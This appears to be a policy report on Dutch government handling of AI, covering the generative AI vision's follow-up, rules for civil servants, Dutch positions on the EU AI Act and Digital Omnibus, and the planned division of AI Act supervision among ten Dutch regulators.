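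Van Huffelen conceded that no existing technique could completely prevent models from presenting false information as fact, but said that cleaner training data and links to checked databases would help. The alliance found the vision vague on artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and asked whether the government was developing a strategy for it. Van Huffelen did not promise a separate strategy, but pointed to the planned monitoring and said that signs of such abilities in a model would count as a systemic risk that its provider had to limit under the AI Act.

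The exchange most relevant to the scandal was about human involvement, which the alliance called a precondition for any AI-assisted decision about people. Van Huffelen answered that the GDPR in principle gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Dutch law makes an exception for simple decisions made in large numbers, such as speeding fines, provided they do not rely on profiling. But a rule that only requires a human to take part would have changed little in the scandal, because officials already reviewed the applications the model selected, without knowing why it had selected them.

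### What happened to the promises

The ministers had promised a progress report by the end of 2024, and Szabó delivered it on 18 December. It was a section of the central government's *Verzamelbrief digitalisering december 2024* (Rijksoverheid, 2024), a nine-page letter that also covered children's screen time and domain names for government websites.

Some of the ideas explored had advanced. The Netherlands had joined a European consortium for language models in January 2024. Officials had worked out three options for a national AI facility: use existing resources, invest more in European facilities, or build a Dutch one. Other work was late or still in preparation. The research organisation TNO was due to finish a survey of generative AI in government by summer 2025, although the vision had announced a yearly one. The Social and Economic Council, which advises the government on work and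 the economy, had received a request for advice in January 2024 and was expected to report in the first part of 2025. Three trials, including a Frisian language model and clearer services at two benefit agencies, depended on a funding application.

The letter did not name GPT-NL, the AI validation team or the advisory body.

GPT-NL was the vision's main example of responsible innovation. TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer, were to build a language model that reflects Dutch and European values and respects the rights of data owners. It was meant to reduce dependence on commercial companies and to serve fields such as healthcare, education and security. The ministers did not expect it to catch up with the leading American models. They wrote that high costs made it almost impossible for Dutch organisations to compete at that level. They scheduled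 work on Dutch and European language models, starting with GPT-NL, for 2023 to 2026. In June 2024 Van Huffelen still presented GPT-NL as part of the answer to unreliable chatbots. The December letter mentioned only a planned trial of an open Dutch language model for public services, with the forensic institute as a partner.

**The AI validation team** consists of software engineers who work with policymakers on tests for generative AI, such as tools that detect bias. In January 2024, the government described the team as already set up in the vision, but as still to come in the launch statement. Its job was to publish tools and benchmarks, and the vision gave it no power to approve or stop a system. The tests could still be useful to regulators and to agencies buying software, if they acted on the results.

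The plan for an **advisory body** has the longest history. Van Huffelen wrote in the newspaper NRC on 6 September 2023, the day of the Catshuis meeting, that she would work on a rapid response team for AI. In October Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) proposed a second motion, which the House adopted, asking for an independent team by the end of March 2024. The vision promised only to explore the idea. In June 2024 officials were still working on the body's design and powers and studying the law on advisory councils. More than a year later, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025) asked for a council of independent AI experts because the government had a blind spot in this area. Two years was a long time to spend designing an early warning system in a field where the ministers themselves expected tenfold growth every year.

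The next cabinet did not formally withdraw the vision, but Szabó announced that its priority actions would become part of the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, a joint plan of central government, provinces, municipalities, water authorities and public service agencies. AI is one of the strategy's six priorities, which also include cloud computing, data and digital resilience. Generative AI thus no longer had a separate programme, though much of the practical work continued.

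### Rules for civil servants

The clearest change was in the rules for the government's own staff. These began with a question, raised in a parliamentary debate in March 2023, about whether generative AI could relieve the shortage of IT workers. Van Huffelen ordered a quick study and took advice from the state's lawyers and the data protection authority.

The resulting rules, summarised in Digital Government's *Preliminary position of the cabinet on Generative AI* (2023), required a risk analysis for every use, consisting of a data protection assessment and an algorithm assessment such as the IAMA. Organisations then had to consult their chief information officer and their data protection officer. The rules also covered trials and work by outside suppliers.

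The rules were strictest for tools the government had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT. Central government staff could not use these where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user could show that they complied. The ministers insisted in the vision that this regulated the technology and did not ban it. For most officials the difference must have been small, because an individual user can hardly prove that an American company trained its model lawfully.

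On 22 April 2025 Szabó replaced the preliminary position with one for all levels of government, which he sent to the House with the Rijksoverheid's *Aanbiedingsbrief bij Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI* (2025). Officials got more freedom to use generative AI for permit applications, replies to the public and decisions. They still had to analyse the risks and use reliable models, and the government encouraged staff training and the use of European and open-source products, according to Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025).

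The examples published with the new rules were modest. The province of South Holland had built a staff-only assistant as a safer alternative to ChatGPT. The municipality of Goes had a chatbot, Guus, that answered residents' questions from a fixed set of sources such as the town's website. Guus could give residents a misleading answer, but neither system decided whether a person received a benefit or owed money.

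The new freedom to use AI in making decisions carries more risk. An official who relies on a generated summary of someone's file may overlook what it leaves out. The required risk analysis is meant to catch such problems, but it only works if agencies do it properly, and the tax authorities have been unable to show meaningful human involvement in decisions that used algorithms. Szabó told the House that government organisations would have to test the position in practice and officials would regularly update the accompanying guide.

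## Dutch positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

For years, Dutch ministers responded to calls for national rules on algorithms by pointing to the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the act came into force on 1 August 2024. It applies directly in the Netherlands, but the country has to appoint its own regulators to enforce most of it.

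### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act's rules get stricter the more a system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It allows high-risk systems on conditions. Their providers, usually the developers, must manage risks and control data quality, and the organisations that use them must arrange human oversight.

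Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already need an outside inspection, such as medical devices. The rest are on a list of about 30 uses in eight areas, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) told the House. The areas include education, work, policing and access to public benefits. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have their own rules because developers can build them into many different systems.

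| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as benefits | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. It began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026).

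### What the Netherlands sought, 2021 to 2023

The cabinet's first assessment of the proposal, in parliamentary series 22 112, is dated 31 May 2021, according to the Tweede Kamer. The cabinet had already resigned over the scandal and was serving as a caretaker. Members of the House sent questions in September. Blok, Grapperhaus and Dekker (2021) answered them a month later in *Beantwoording schriftelijk overleg BNC-fiches AI en reactie brief Rathenau Instituut*, and also responded to seven points from the Rathenau Institute.

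The Netherlands then negotiated as one of 27 governments in the Council of the EU, which had to agree on a text with the European Parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer, when members of the House asked in 2023 how the Dutch position on general-purpose AI compared with those of France and Germany, the cabinet replied that it could not discuss the positions because they were not public. This makes it hard to attribute any clause to the Netherlands alone.

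The Commission's proposal predated ChatGPT and had no separate rules for **general-purpose AI** models. The European Parliament wanted duties for the foundation models behind some general-purpose systems. The Dutch cabinet thought this left a gap and preferred the Council's text, which concentrated on the systems built with general-purpose models. The final act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source ones, and adds heavier duties for models that pose systemic risks. This provides the broad coverage the cabinet wanted, but through rules for models rather than systems.

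The Commission proposed that providers register high-risk systems in an EU database. In December 2022 the Council extended this duty to public bodies that use such systems, and the final act kept the extension. Police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. The AI Act thus contains the kind of legal duty Van Huffelen had been waiting for, but only for high-risk AI, while the Dutch register also covers simpler algorithms.

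A **fundamental rights impact assessment** examines, before an AI system is used, how it may affect people's rights. The European Parliament added the requirement in June 2023, after both the Commission's proposal and the Council's text had left it out. The final duty is narrower than the one the Dutch House had requested from its own government, since it applies only to high-risk AI and mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services.

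The Commission proposed banning the police from using biometrics to identify people in public spaces in real time, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. The Council, which includes the Dutch government, kept exceptions, while the European Parliament voted for a complete ban. The final text, which is closer to the Council's position than the Parliament's, lets the police use the exceptions if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves.

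The scandal is a good argument for registration and impact assessments, because both require a public body to describe a model before using it. It has little relevance to police cameras or the models behind chatbots. The Netherlands would probably have ended up with nearly the same law without the scandal, since the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament each contributed parts of the AI Act's final text.

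### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before the high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it presented as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, set out the Dutch position in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Beantwoording vragen inzake Fiche* (2026), dated 9 March.

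The standards and guidelines that explain how to comply were late, so the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. GroenLinks-PvdA objected that organisations would work with risky systems for longer. Aerdts preferred to get the guidance out quickly and wanted a shorter delay for the listed uses, but she saw too little support in the Council. She also conceded that rules do not necessarily reduce risk if organisations cannot tell how to meet them.

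She expected more success on registration. The Commission had proposed to drop the duty to register systems used in a high-risk area if their providers consider them harmless because they perform only limited or procedural tasks. The cabinet objected that this would make supervision harder and save companies very little. The objection is strong, because providers make this judgement themselves and a regulator can hardly check systems it does not know about. By March there seemed to be enough support in the Council to keep the duty.

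Aerdts was less protective of the rule that organisations must ensure their staff understand AI. The Commission wanted governments to encourage training instead. She found the existing duty too vague and said a legal duty was not the only way to promote understanding of AI. The AP disagreed, telling two senators that training should be compulsory because AI systems are becoming more complex and more intrusive (Fiers and Van de Sanden, 2026, *Verslag van de rapporteurs van de Eerste Kamer*).

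The procedure drew the widest criticism. The Commission had not formally assessed the consequences, and the AP considered the staff working document it used instead too general and superficial. D66 asked whether the cabinet would make its support conditional on a full assessment. Aerdts promised to keep asking for more analysis of the proposals that touched fundamental rights, but did not set that condition. According to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Council reached its compromise while a temporary House committee was still examining the constitutional aspects of the AI proposal.

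The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights raised a concern about how bodies that protect fundamental rights would get documents about high-risk AI systems. The original AI Act lets them demand these documents directly, but the Commission's proposal would make them go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act in its field.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (Europees Parlement, 2026), and the amendment took effect in July. The listed uses received the full 16-month delay, not the shorter one the Dutch had sought.

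A companion proposal would change the GDPR, including its rule on automated decisions. GroenLinks-PvdA feared that a ban with exceptions ("no, unless") would become a permission with conditions ("yes, unless"). The cabinet proposed an explanatory passage stating that people's rights stay the same. Bits of Freedom and another privacy group reminded the senators that several algorithms had already discriminated against people in the Netherlands. They added that a human check protects people only if the official has enough information, time and freedom to depart from the algorithm's outcome. Officials in the benefits scandal did not have enough information.

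### Ten supervisors

The cabinet asked the AP's algorithm department and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), a technical regulator that oversees telecoms networks, how to organise supervision under the AI Act. They delivered their final advice on 7 November 2024, after consulting the other regulators. *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (RDI, 2024) divided up the roles and urged the regulators to prepare while the government wrote the Dutch implementing law, because the AI Act's deadlines were already running. It made enough money and staff a condition for taking on the new tasks.

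The AI Act required countries to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Aerdts did not publish her plan until 20 April 2026. She wrote that the cabinet had chosen a careful design and accepted that the Dutch law would be late. She justified the plan by the need for safe AI, public trust and innovation, and did not mention the childcare benefits scandal, which Van Huffelen had cited in 2022 when setting up the algorithm supervisor.

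The plan has ten market surveillance authorities.

| Authority | Proposed field |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority (AP) | Most listed high-risk uses, including benefits, education, work, police and migration; banned practices and transparency outside finance |
| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) | Radio equipment; part of critical infrastructure |
| Transport inspectorate (ILT) | The rest of critical infrastructure; pleasure boats, cable cars |
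| Financial markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) | Financial firms, including credit scores and insurance premiums |
| Product safety authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machines |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, professional machines |
| Health inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI used by most courts |
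| Chair of the Council of State's judicial division | AI used by that division |

The RDI would also be the central contact point for the Commission and anyone with questions. Together with the AP, it would promote a uniform reading of the law, share good practice and support joint investigations. Aerdts's letter does not empower either of them to overrule the other regulators, so this coordination would depend on agreement, much as the algorithm department's does now.

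The AP would supervise the AI Act through an independent branch alongside data protection. One board member would represent the branch, and its decisions would require that member's consent.

The Dutch government's draft implementation act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would let regulators order a system's withdrawal and, where necessary, use a false identity to gain access to one. They could also impose the AI Act's maximum fines. For companies, these are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, whichever is higher, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. To protect judicial independence, the draft would not give its enforcement powers to the two authorities for the courts. According to Conventus Law, the Netherlands has not used the AI Act's limited room for extra national requirements. It could have tried to use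 that room to make the law stricter in response to the scandal.

### A municipality's fraud model

Suppose a municipality wants to start using a machine-learning model in 2028 to pick welfare recipients for a fraud check, as Rotterdam once did.

It would first have to establish that the model is legally an AI system. A model trained on earlier investigations almost certainly is, but a few criteria that officials wrote themselves, like those of the student finance agency DUO, may not be. If they are not, the high-risk rules would not apply, however unfair the selection was.

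The high-risk list covers AI that public bodies use to assess whether people are entitled to benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but never when the system profiles people, and scoring residents on their personal characteristics is profiling. The municipality would therefore probably fail if it argued that its model only selects files and that officials decide, although a court could still have to decide whether choosing whom to check counts as assessing entitlement.

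Before using the model, the municipality would carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment would describe how and how often the municipality will use the model, which groups the model may affect and what harm they could suffer. It would also set out who oversees the model and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The municipality would send the results to the AP and register its use of the model in the EU database.

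The AP would receive the assessment but would not have to approve it. No outside body would inspect the model beforehand either, because providers of benefit systems may assess their own products. If the municipality had built the model itself, it would also be the provider.

A resident who suspected discrimination could complain to the AP, which could demand documents and order changes. The AP could also fine the municipality for skipping the impact assessment or refusing a required explanation of a decision, because the draft's article on fines has no exception for public bodies. The AP's data protection branch could investigate the same model under the GDPR. The RDI would mainly help regulators interpret the law consistently.

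If a model is already in use when the AI Act's high-risk duties start, public bodies have until August 2030 to make it comply, unless someone significantly changes its design.

### Fragmentation and money

Members of five parties questioned the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). D66, the CDA and JA21 asked how ten authorities would avoid interpreting the same law differently. JA21 also asked who would settle disputes and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. The VVD complained that Aerdts had explained the choice to spread supervision but had not justified it.

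Her letter contains a partial defence of the plan. Organisations would keep the regulator they know, and the AI Act itself points to the existing authorities for products and finance. The AP would supervise most high-risk uses that affect citizens' dealings with government. With ten regulators, the plan therefore looks more fragmented than it would be for someone on benefits, but the question about disputes is still a good one.

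In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), dated 11 June, the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) called the draft act implementing the EU AI Act workable under certain conditions, but objected to how it divides powers between the AFM and the central bank. Two lenders using the same kind of credit model could answer to different regulators, depending on which one licensed them. The AFM wants both regulators to enforce the bans and high-risk rules, with the AFM protecting consumers and the central bank overseeing the soundness of firms.

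It also pointed out that the draft would not let it publish warnings or sanctions. It had budgeted for four full-time staff, which it now considers too few. It would supervise about 6,600 licence holders of its own and have some duties at 340 firms licensed by the central bank. That is roughly 1,700 firms per budgeted staff member, though many may use no AI that the act covers.

The AP was more positive. Wolfsen, then its chair, was pleased that the cabinet had adopted almost all of the advice from the AP and the RDI, according to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*. But the cabinet has not met the funding condition attached to that advice. Aerdts wrote that regulators might need extra funds or have to shift existing ones. The left-wing party PRO thought it unrealistic to expect no substantial extra costs and feared that the AP would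 have to choose between its tasks. Monterie reported that the AP's total budget is also due to shrink in 2027.

On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026), joined by Zwinkels of the CDA, noted in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.* that the government had reserved no money for this supervision from 2028 onward. The AI Act obliges countries to give their regulators adequate resources. They asked the government to work out what supervision requires and to tell the House before the spring budget memorandum of 2027, but did not ask for a specific sum. The high-risk duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, so the first full year of supervising them will be 2028, for which no money has been reserved.

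### What regulators can enforce in the meantime

In a decision note, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat planned to take the bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026, then to the Council of State for advice and afterwards to the House. Aerdts had written that she could submit it only once it was fully funded. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have reached the House. If the government settles the funding in the spring memorandum, both chambers would have little more than half a year to pass the law before the high-risk duties begin.

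Until then, the bans and transparency duties bind companies and public bodies, but Dutch regulators lack the powers the bill would give them. The AFM says it cannot supervise compliance with the AI Act until it is formally designated. The AP expects to question organisations about staff training only once it has formal powers. The VVD asked whether the Commission might reprimand the Netherlands for the delay.

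Regulators can still use their older powers, such as the GDPR powers the AP used against the tax authorities, but these do not help with a banned or undisclosed use of AI that breaks only the AI Act.

In August 2026 the AP urged public bodies, and companies in fields such as healthcare and public transport, to practise the fundamental rights impact assessment before it becomes compulsory. Monterie reported that the AP had published guidance and opened a pilot, with sign-up until 21 September, in which participants try out the European reporting template and get feedback. The pilot may help organisations discover which AI systems they use, but it is voluntary, so those that know least about the systems they use can stay away.
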